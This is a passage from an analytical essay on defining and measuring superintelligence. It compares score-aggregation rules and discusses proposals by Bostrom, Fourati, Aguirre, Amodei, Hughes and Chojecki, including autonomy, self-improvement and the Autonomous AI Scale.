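| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Share of domains passed | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
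| Minimum | The lowest score | 0.01 |

The system is more than twice as good as an expert by the arithmetic mean. The weak domain hardly affects the result, since a score of zero there would also give 2.40. Averaging lets a surplus in one domain make up for a shortfall in another. This is a strange way to judge whether one system can do everything, though it may be reasonable for a company that can hire a person to do the fifth job.

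The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so proportional differences matter. If a system is three times as good as the expert in four domains and a hundred times worse in the fifth, the product of its scores is 81 × 0.01 = 0.81. The fifth root is 0.96, just below expert level. Raising the weakest score from 0.01 to 0.0125 would bring the geometric mean above 1, although the system would still be 80 times worse than the expert in that domain.

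Counting the domains passed ignores the size of each success or failure. Suppose a score of 1 matches the expert. A system that scored 1.01 in four domains and 0.99 in the fifth would pass 80% of them, the same share as a system that scored above 2 in four domains and failed the fifth. A tester can represent "greatly exceeds" by raising the pass mark to 2. The second system would still pass in four domains, while the first would pass in none.

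The minimum depends only on the weakest domain. A system that scored 0.01 in one domain and a million in the other four would have the same minimum, 0.01, as a useless system that scored 0.01 in all five.

### GPT-5 under stricter rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied several of these rules to the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. He used a general formula that includes them as special cases. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in *n* domains, the generalized mean is:

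*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains more heavily, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lowering *p* therefore makes it harder for strong domains to compensate for weak ones.

In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5's result falls from 58% with the arithmetic mean (one point above the published total) to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve GPT-5's geometric mean to about 8%, with no change in what the model can do.

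For an overall score, Fourati averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He supported this measure by noting that it was close to the models' results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. On one, ARC-AGI-2, versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and a benchmark with easier puzzles would have matched a different average.

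His more useful result comes from imagining a successor that scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but his combined score would rise substantially. A developer trying to raise the mean could work on any domain, while one trying to raise the combined score would have a strong reason to improve the weakest.

### Whether one weakness should decide the result

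Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall yet have no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly objects to equal weights, because a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points towards AGI for its speed.

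The argument for penalizing weaknesses assumes that abilities depend on each other. Fourati points out that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, and that poor working memory can limit a person's reasoning. This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't establish that a machine's abilities depend on each other in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, which suggests that they may not.

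A system may also work around a weakness. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a great deal of text in their working memory, or reduce factual errors by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Keeping a long text in working memory, for example, takes a lot of computation and eventually fails for work that lasts weeks. The researchers want to test whether a system has the underlying abilities.

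DeepMind's paper focuses on what a system accomplishes and recommends testing it together with its built-in tools. This is closer to Bostrom's definition, which refers to performance and doesn't require the machine to succeed in a human way. If a system with a searchable diary remembers last month's meetings as well as a person does, its lack of a humanlike memory shouldn't count against it. A month-long test would reveal a diary that fails after three weeks.

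### The rule closest to Bostrom's wording

Counting the domains in which a system passes fits Bostrom's definition best, because "greatly exceeds" sets a pass mark for each domain and "virtually all" requires a high share of passes. I. J. Good's stricter "all" corresponds to taking the system's lowest score across domains.

The arithmetic mean is a poor fit because it could classify a chess program as a superintelligence. If the program scored 60 at chess and zero in 19 other domains, its mean would be 3, higher than the mean of the system in the five-domain example. Bostrom explicitly excluded programs that are smart only at chess.

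He never said how many failures "virtually all" allows. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms humans in 17 of 20 domains, or 85%. The system in the five-domain example passes in four, or 80%, which most readers would probably hesitate to call "virtually all."

A count also gives every failure the same weight. If judging whether a melody contains a wrong note and planning are each a domain, being unable to do the first lowers the count as much as being unable to do the second. One remedy is to require a large lead in most domains and at least ordinary adult competence in the rest. The five-domain system would then clearly fail because of its score of 0.01.

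DeepMind's paper sets a separate requirement for each of ten faculties and does not average across them. It compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. In one of its example profiles, the system reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty. A stronger test would require the system to match the best person in the sample on each faculty, but the paper notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. One exceptional volunteer could also raise the required score considerably.

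### Savants

Some definitions do not require generality. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls a system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. His examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold.

Without the requirement of generality, calculators would have counted as superintelligent for decades, because they are far faster and more accurate than people at arithmetic.

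In a footnote, Sotos rejects the alternative term "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordier and, in his view, corrupts Bostrom's definition. This is a little unfair to the people who use it, since Bostrom himself wrote about an "engineering superintelligence", and Erler and Müller took the idea of domain-specific superintelligence from him. The qualifier in these phrases shows that the claim is limited, so Sotos's complaint applies more strongly when someone omits it.

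Sotos wanted a separate word because he thought savants were the more urgent danger. A malicious person with software that excels at biology could design a deadly microbe without waiting for a machine that excels at everything. In his example, 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, which gives civilization a median remaining lifetime of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance as one biologist shortens this by only 28 days.

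That example depends mostly on the assumption of equal danger. Sotos also considered a superintelligence with a 5% annual chance of ending civilization, which he equated to 50,000 additional biologists. This would reduce civilization's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. He replied that a world with 50,000 people capable of such an attack was both nearer and more probable than a murderous machine. Whether or not he was right about that, a narrow system can be dangerous enough to need its own name and test.

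The boundary between narrow and general can also be hard to draw. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI adviser with better moral judgment than any human expert. They say it would be superhuman specifically at moral reasoning and need not be a form of AGI. But people face moral questions about medicine, war, money and their families, so a good adviser would need to understand all of these subjects well. Erler and Müller suggest that if such an adviser were possible, equally capable advisers on careers, health and happiness probably would be too. Together, these systems might pass in many of the domains on a general list.

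### Medical and personal superintelligence

Companies have adopted the word "superintelligence" for products and research programmes. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* on MAI-DxO, its AI system for diagnosing patients. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), from the company's AI division, Microsoft AI, describes the study. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis, as a doctor does with a new patient.

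Microsoft AI reported that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, so its lead was 33 percentage points instead of 47.

This is a large margin in a task that matters, and the study specifies the human comparison group, the cases and what counts as a correct answer, which general definitions tend to leave vague. A narrow claim is much easier to check than a general one. A hospital deciding whether to use such a system also doesn't need to know whether it can write novels or run a company, and patients could benefit from it long before anyone builds a system that excels at everything.

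The results still fall short of "medical superintelligence" under the stricter standards for human comparison. Generalists are a sensible comparison group for a patient's first consultation, but a patient with a rare disease may end up seeing a specialist. Beating generalists doesn't show that the system would beat the right specialist for each case. Besides diagnosing patients, doctors have to examine them, choose treatments with them and notice when a treatment isn't working. If a tester counted each of these tasks as a separate domain, success at diagnosis would count as a pass in only one of them.

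Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" departs from Bostrom in another way. In a July 2025 letter with that title, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described AI that would know its users well, understand their goals and help achieve them. He contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Unlike "medical", which limits the tasks, "personal" indicates whom the system would serve. The phrase makes sense as a business goal, but "personal" doesn't specify a measurable ability or a level of performance. An assistant could be personal at any level of ability, including superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

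The objection that these uses change the subject is fair. Bostrom was concerned with systems that could acquire whatever abilities they lacked and outmanoeuvre people in general, and a system that only diagnoses patients raises little of that concern. A system with the same lead over human experts in hacking or AI research would raise much more, despite being just as narrow. Calling all of these systems "superintelligence" makes it hard to tell what a company is promising or what a law restricting superintelligence would forbid. "Superhuman at diagnosis" would describe MAI-DxO's results more accurately, provided the reader also learns which humans it beat.

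## Autonomy, speed, copying and self-improvement as requirements

Bostrom's definition depends only on how well a system performs. Many engineers and executives also require the system to act on its own, run faster than a person, exist in many copies or improve itself.

Properties such as autonomy, speed, copying and self-improvement can be part of what "superintelligence" means, a likely cause of it, or a warning sign. In the case of a flood, water covering normally dry land is part of what the word means. Heavy rain is a likely cause, but rain often drains away harmlessly, and a burst dam can flood a valley in dry weather. A rising river gauge reading is a warning sign, which is useful because it comes before the flood.

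If a system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without a property such as autonomy or speed, that property isn't part of the meaning. A property also isn't enough by itself if a system could have it and still fail the definition. Deciding whether it is a cause or a warning sign of superintelligence takes further evidence about how AI develops.

Two imaginary systems make good test cases. An "oracle" answers questions far better than the best human experts in virtually every field but does nothing else. A "self-rewriter" improves its own code very quickly every night but is still worse than an ordinary adult at almost everything.

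### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as combining high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reads the initials as "autonomous general intelligence". At the time, he thought only humans had all three. AI systems might, for example, be general but need constant oversight, or act autonomously within a limited scope.

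Bostrom's definition already covers generality ("virtually all domains") and intelligence ("greatly exceeds"). Aguirre adds autonomy as a requirement for full AGI. He defines superintelligence separately, as AI that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms collective human expertise. That definition doesn't mention autonomy, but he probably assumes it, since he describes superintelligence as going beyond full AGI.

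The oracle meets Bostrom's definition without autonomy. Suppose a hospital manager describes each day's problems to it and follows its advice, and the hospital does far better than it would under the best human managers. The manager carries out the plan, but the cognitive performance is the oracle's. Genewein and colleagues also think a system could, in theory, answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing its own goals. The oracle would fail at tasks where relaying its answers takes too long, such as defending a computer network during an attack, but the definition's "virtually all" allows a few failures.

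A system can also be autonomous without being very capable. A program that reorders stock for a shop without asking anyone is autonomous but far from superintelligent. For this reason, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can let a weak agent handle simple tasks alone, or make a capable one stop regularly for the user's feedback.

A definition that requires autonomy must also specify whether autonomy means the ability to act alone or permission to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an agent can technically do alone separately from what its operator allows. If the definition required permission, a system could stop counting as a superintelligence because its operator began requiring approval for its actions, even if its abilities stayed the same.

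Requiring the ability to work alone makes more sense, but much of that ability is just competence at long tasks. Aguirre points out that someone who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. For a 100-step task, the success rate falls below 5%. A tester who includes long tasks among the domains doesn't need a separate condition for autonomy.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether they require autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes an early definition that requires "autonomous self-control". The later "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues grades autonomy on a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, so a system's performance level doesn't depend on its autonomy.

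Aguirre has good reason to emphasize autonomy, because he wants to identify dangerous systems. He proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties, and safe harbors for more limited and controllable ones. But a system without autonomy can be dangerous too, since someone could ask the oracle to design a weapon. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list capability, autonomy, outside access and persistence as separate factors in the risk from AI acting on its own, and add that people can misuse systems with little autonomy to cause severe harm.

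### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a longer list. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the list first appeared in an earlier essay about the benefits of AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 2024. The later essay is about the risks. "Powerful AI" in his sense:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
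- can use everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet;
- can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary;
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
- can have its copies work separately or together.

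He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The list sets a lower bar for quality than Bostrom's definition. "Most relevant fields" is weaker than "virtually all domains", and a system could meet the list's standard by being only slightly smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The number and speed of copies make up for this. A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as 10 to 100 million people. Powerful AI therefore resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and at 100 times human speed it just reaches the factor he suggested for speed superintelligence.

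None of the properties that the list adds to expertise is necessary or sufficient for Bostrom's general definition:

| Property | Superintelligent without it | Has it but is not superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Full use of a computer | The oracle, which only exchanges text | An office assistant program with full access that constantly makes mistakes |
| Long tasks without supervision | The oracle, which leaves the work to people | A program that records the weather for years |
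| Many copies | A single machine that outperforms every expert | A calculator app on a billion phones |
| High speed | A machine that works at human speed but has far better ideas | A spelling checker |

Speed is the hardest of these to separate from performance. A machine that took a year to answer each question could produce brilliant physics but couldn't hold a conversation or treat an emergency patient. If it failed at enough urgent tasks, it would not exceed humans in virtually all domains. A tester can account for speed by setting time limits on the tasks that need them.

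Speed also varies between tasks within one system. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned all its speed points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

Amodei acknowledges that the physical world may limit how much a fast system can achieve. Suppose a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster would make the project about nine times faster, because the waiting time stays the same. If waiting takes up half the project, the same increase in thinking speed would make it less than twice as fast.

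The number of copies that can run depends on the available hardware as well as the model. Amodei assumes that a developer can run millions of copies on the computers that trained the model. A thief who copied the same model onto a few machines could run far fewer, though each would be just as capable. The number of copies is therefore an awkward requirement for a regulator who wants to classify a model before its release, because it depends on who will run the model.

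### The advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. The examples below show how each could help a system with only expert-level skill produce more than any human expert.

| Advantage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information very quickly | Reading every document in a huge lawsuit in an afternoon |
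| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or following many lines of thought in parallel | Trying a thousand approaches to a proof while a mathematician tries one |
| Working memory and memorization | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Comparing all the studies in a field and finding a contradiction that everyone missed |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a different computer, possibly while running | Transferring a half-finished project to faster hardware |
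| Lossless replication | Copying the program together with everything it has learned | Learning a hospital's procedures once, then starting work on every ward |
| Sharing of experience | Passing on what one copy learns to the others | Correcting a mistake everywhere after one copy makes it |

Copying is the clearest example of how much difference these properties could make. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas someone with enough computers could multiply the number of artificial researchers by 20 within hours.

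More copies help only if they don't all approach a problem the same way. If an expert-level system has a 10% chance of solving a problem and 100 copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But if a shared blind spot leads every copy to make the same attempt, the chance is still 10%. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much nearly identical models can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from specialists with different skills. Sharing experience has limits too, because a record of what another system did may not contain enough information about cause and effect for a system to learn good decisions from it.

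Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to ASI. They may be right about the group, but this doesn't make digital advantages such as speed and copying part of what superintelligence means. Biological enhancement, one of the routes Bostrom examined, could make a person superintelligent without any of these advantages, and an ordinary chess program has most of them without being superintelligent. They are better understood as likely causes of superintelligence. Aguirre leaves copying and the merging of skills out of his definitions and mentions them in a footnote about the advantages AI would have as a competitor to humans. His definition of superintelligence includes speed, but only as one of several ways in which such a system could outperform people.

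### Endless discovery

A less familiar requirement is open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) argues that any ASI must keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

To define this formally, they imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or theories, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

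- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a *T*′ after *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). However hard one artifact is to predict, a harder one follows eventually.
- **Learnability:** for any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more artifacts always makes a given future one easier to predict.

For example, both conditions hold if an engineer who has seen *t* of a machine's aircraft designs predicts design *T* with an error of *T* − *t*. After seeing ten designs, her error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so later designs are harder to predict. After seeing five more, her error for the 20th falls to 5, so she is learning.

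A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer soon learns the overall pattern and has nothing left to discover. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new channel fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

A system can be open-ended without being superintelligent. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Hughes and colleagues give it as an example of an open-ended system because its successive versions during training kept finding ways to beat people who had studied the earlier ones.

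"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" starts from the definition of ASI by Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to do a wide range of tasks better than any human. It argues that because people and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, a system that outperforms them must be capable of it too. This is a good argument for requiring skill at discovery, which is surely a domain of interest, but a weaker one for requiring that discovery never end. A system that made better discoveries than all human scientists for ten years and then ran out of ideas would have greatly exceeded human performance during that time.

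Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that kept acquiring surprising new skills in simulated games for about a month of training before its progress began to level off. Under this version, a tester could require, for example, a year of open-ended discovery, but no finite test could show that discovery will never stop.

The learnability condition causes a more serious problem. As Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, a system whose discoveries became too advanced for people to understand would no longer be open-ended to a human observer. If learnability were part of the definition, a system could therefore stop being a superintelligence by improving, and the term would exclude the systems furthest beyond human understanding. Hughes and colleagues have a practical reason for the condition, since people can't supervise or make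 good use of work they don't understand. That makes learnability a sensible goal for developers, even if it doesn't belong in the definition.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that large models were not open-ended because they learned from fixed datasets, and that they had trouble producing new and correct solutions to planning tasks. Their doubts about new solutions soon became outdated. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list AI systems that had found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

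### Whether self-improvement belongs in the definition

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some definitions require it or give it a number, as the Autonomous AI Scale does with its self-improvement coefficient. Others keep it separate. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and say that it could lead to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement as a separate milestone. Amodei leaves it off his list of properties, though he believes the process has begun and that AI might autonomously build its next generation within one or two years.

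Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require self-improvement. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can meet it even if its owners never allow anyone to change its code. Nor is self-improvement enough, since a system that rewrites itself every night can still fall short of the definition.

Two related abilities, learning new skills and doing AI research, have a stronger claim to be part of the meaning. People can learn new skills, so a system that couldn't would do worse than humans in many domains. Morris and colleagues count this among the abilities a general system needs, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and Aguirre requires it for full AGI. People also do AI research, so it belongs on any long list of cognitive tasks. But a system can be excellent at AI research without ever applying it to itself. The oracle, for example, could explain how to build a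 better oracle and let its owners decide whether to build it.

Anyone who does require self-improvement has to specify what kind. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

- "genetic" improvement, in which AI produces better code, designs or chips for later systems;
- "memetic" improvement, in which AI produces data, tools or written results that later systems learn from;
- "cooperative" improvement, in which groups of AI systems specialize, work more efficiently and use the savings to grow and specialize further.

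AlphaZero improved by learning from games against itself while its underlying design stayed fixed, so a loose requirement for self-improvement would include a board-game program. Requiring a system to rewrite its own code without human help would be strict enough to exclude one that became superintelligent through better data alone.

One well-known prediction is that superintelligence will arise from recursive self-improvement. If the definition of superintelligence requires this origin, no evidence could refute the prediction. A system that outperformed everyone at everything wouldn't count if human engineers had built it without recursive self-improvement.

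A milder definition could require only the ability to self-improve. It would leave open whether the first superintelligence arises through self-improvement or is built by human engineers, but it would make the claim that a superintelligence can improve itself true by definition. If the definition leaves self-improvement out, the claims that a superintelligence will arise this way and that it will be able to improve itself are both predictions that could be wrong. This is the better choice for anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion, because the explosion should be a conclusion of the argument and not an assumption built into the definition.

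The prediction is far from certain. Suppose two self-rewriting systems start at 10% of expert level and both reach 20% after a month. One keeps doubling its score every month, so it passes expert level during the fourth month. The other gains only half as much each month as it did the month before, so it goes from 20% to 25%, then 27.5%, and never exceeds 30%. An observer could not tell from their scores at the end of the first month which one would pass expert level.

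Aguirre expects something more like the doubling case. He thinks rapid, runaway progress is likely once AI is as good as human researchers at AI research. He describes several feedback loops, from investment in better hardware, which takes years, to AI systems building their own software tools, which takes days or weeks. Genewein and colleagues are less sure. They treat self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithm and large groups of cooperating AI systems. They think it might stall because nobody can judge superhuman work quickly and reliably enough to guide further improvement, or because the resources needed grow too fast.

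Much of this disagreement is about whether the slow loops hold back the fast ones. Automated researchers that think 100 times faster than people would still have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips. If they can find most improvements without large experiments or new chips, progress could be very fast.

Self-improvement may still be a useful warning sign, even though it can give false alarms. Companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research long before any system outperforms humans at everything. But a law that applied only to superintelligence would not cover a self-improving system that had not yet reached that level, however quickly it was improving. Lawmakers who want to intervene earlier need a separate rule, such as a ban on automating AI research.

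## A fully specified engineering definition: the Autonomous AI Scale

The Autonomous AI Scale includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence, and every part of that definition is meant to be checkable. Chojecki (2025) proposed the scale in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. It has six levels, from office software that follows a fixed script (level 0) through AGI (level 4) to superintelligence (level 5). The paper's title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use.

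Chojecki's definition includes every parameter that Bostrom left open, but it doesn't give numbers for several of them. Whoever runs the tests has to choose those numbers and publish them beforehand. While Hendrycks and colleagues test cognitive abilities, Chojecki wanted to measure what a system can reliably get done.

### The test battery

Every score on the scale comes from a test battery with eight parts:

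- a finite set of tasks;
- a division of the tasks into families, with at least five tasks in each;
- a scoring rule that gives each attempt a quality between 0 and 1;
- a pass mark for each task;
- a rule for drawing tasks at random;
- a set of "drifts", which are changes to the surroundings, such as a renamed button on a website;
- random seeds, which let other people repeat a run;
- a price list that converts computing time, software fees and human minutes into one cost.

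Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this battery includes drifts, which are changes in the environment. For example, a program that books a table by clicking the third button on a page will fail when the restaurant moves the button.

Chojecki outlined a benchmark called OWA-Bench to supply the tasks. In one part, an agent must plan, build and maintain a small software product for thirty days while the testers report bugs and update the components the product relies on. In another, the agent must find an unfamiliar online service, work out its data format and use it to produce a report. Chojecki described what the tasks should include but left creating them to later papers.

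### Ten axes and one index

The battery produces scores on ten axes, each from 0 to 1. The table gives each axis's default minimum score for levels 2 to 4 and its weight in the overall index.

| Axis | What it measures | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions in a row without human help | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Generality | Share of task families with adequate quality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
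| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Memory | How slowly it forgets and how well it finds stored facts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools, and success when they change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Self-revision | Improvements it makes to itself | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Sociality | Gain from working as several agents on the same budget | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
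| Embodiment | Safe and reliable control of robots | Optional | Optional | Optional | 0.5 |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the probabilities it states | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed to standard per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Testers convert a raw result *r* into an axis score by choosing a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U* and calculating (*r* − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*). Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Suppose the lower anchor is a simple AI agent that completes 2 tasks per dollar, and the upper anchor is an expert team that completes 10. A system that completes 6 tasks per dollar then scores 0.5, and any system that completes 10 or more scores 1.

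The meaning of a score therefore depends on the upper anchor. Chojecki suggests setting it at the performance of an expert team or the highest possible result on a hard set of problems, but later in the paper he sets it at the level of a typical well-educated adult. A score of 0.9 could mean that a system is close to an expert team or only close to a well-educated adult.

The overall score, the AAI-Index, is a weighted geometric mean. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the axis scores, *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ their weights and *W* the sum of the weights, then:

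Index = (*x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀)^(1/*W*)

With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth has an index of (0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) = 0.72, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.82. With Chojecki's default weights, the index is 0.65 if the weak axis is self-revision and 0.81 if it is embodiment.

He also offers a stricter version that multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. In the equal-weight example, this factor is √(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or one third, so the index falls from 0.72 to 0.24, which makes the weak axis hard for a developer to overlook.

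### Measuring self-improvement

Self-revision has the most weight of any axis. Chojecki illustrates it with an agent that gives itself a new index for searching its records. Before the change, 78% of the facts it retrieves hold up when checked, and afterwards 84% do. Part of that rise might have nothing to do with the change, so testers also run a frozen copy of the system. The frozen copy goes from 78% to 80%. The gain that the agent can take credit for is:

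(0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04

Testers then multiply the gain by an autonomy factor, which is the average of the agent's shares of the work in proposing, carrying out and checking the change. With a factor of 0.9, the revision contributes 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Dividing this by a target for the total gain, 0.10 in the example, gives a raw score of 0.36.

Subtracting the frozen copy's gain is a good safeguard, but the formula does not count revisions that make the system worse. An agent that gained 0.04 and then lost it, three times in a row, would accumulate 3 × 0.036 = 0.108, enough for the maximum score even though it ended up no better than it started.

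The self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa), would expose such an agent because it measures net progress. It is the rise in the index divided by the resources spent to achieve it. If an agent's index goes from 0.50 to 0.56 while it spends $20,000, κ is 0.003 per $1,000. Because the divisor is spending instead of time, a company can't raise κ just by spending faster.

But the index can't exceed 1, so no system can keep κ above a fixed minimum forever. If the minimum is 0.01 per $1,000, a system with an index of 0.95 can meet it for only another $5,000. A system that reached a perfect score would have a κ of zero, and because Level 4 requires sustained self-improvement, it would no longer count as AGI.

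Chojecki recognized that the index's ceiling compresses progress and proposed measuring progress on a stretched scale, such as −ln(1 − *C*), where *C* is the index. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75, because each halves the remaining distance to 1. He uses a stretched scale at level 5, but his basic gate for level 4 uses the ordinary index.

### Two closure tests

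The scale also includes two tests of whether a system can look after itself.

Maintenance closure requires a system to keep most of its performance under drift, without human repairs. At level 2, it must keep at least 80% of its index for seven days. A system that starts at 0.60 must therefore stay at or above 0.48 while the testers rearrange websites and update software libraries.

Expansion closure requires a system to find, install and use at least one new family of tools, and to improve significantly on tasks that need them. The testers then disable the tools. Suppose an agent discovers a mapping service and its score for planning deliveries rises from 0.55 to 0.70. If disabling the service brings the score back to 0.55, the service caused the gain. If the score stays at 0.69, the agent probably improved for some other reason.

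Both tests would be useful to a business that wants to leave a system running unattended, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require a system to pass them or to be autonomous.

### The gates from level 0 to level 4

A system's level is the highest one at which it passes every gate. From level 2 upwards, the gates include the axis minimums.

| Level | Name | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed automation | Autonomy of 0.95 on scripted work; fails after minor drift |
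| 1 | Agentic language model | Autonomy of 0.5 and planning of 0.3; at least three tools, with 60% success under mild drift |
| 2 | Self-improving AI | κ above zero for a week in at least one domain; maintenance closure |
| 3 | "Baby AGI" | κ above a published minimum in several domains; memory that lasts through a 30-day project; expansion closure |
| 4 | Full AGI | As good as human professionals in every task family; sustained κ across domains; costs competitive with expert teams; both closures |

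These gates make the aggregation rule much stricter than the geometric mean alone. A system with nine axes at 0.9 and memory at 0.1 has a fairly high index, but it can't get past level 1. Up to level 4, the index affects a system's level mainly through κ.

The oracle meets Bostrom's definition just by answering questions, but it would fail even level 1 of the scale, which requires a system to use three tools.

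No real system has been rated on the scale. Chojecki scores only four imaginary systems, and he says those scores are synthetic. The best of them, an "Orchestrator" that coordinates several agents, has a κ of 0.012. He describes it as approaching level 3, though it meets only one of the nine axis minimums, the one for tool economy.

The invented scores don't follow the formula either. Chojecki gives an ordinary language-model agent an index of 0.40 and a self-revision score of zero. The index is a geometric mean, so, as he says, a zero on any axis makes it zero. The 0.40 is the arithmetic mean of the agent's scores. Levels 0 and 1 both require zero self-revision, so every system at those levels should have an index of zero.

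### Level 5

To count as a superintelligence, a system has to pass six gates on the same battery:

- **Superhuman coverage:** it outperforms teams of human experts in every task family by a standardized margin of at least ζ (zeta), for which Chojecki suggests 2.
- **Curvature:** its improvement per unit of resources is steady or accelerating in at least 80% of families, and slows only slightly in the others.
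- **Coordination and understanding:** it scores at least 0.9 for sociality and world-model fidelity, and for embodiment if it controls robots.
- **Economic dominance:** it scores at least 0.9 for economic throughput under common price limits.
- **Innovation:** it scores at least 0.8 on a combined rate of adopting new tools and successfully revising itself.
- **Two further leaps:** its index is two fixed steps above level 4 on the stretched scale.

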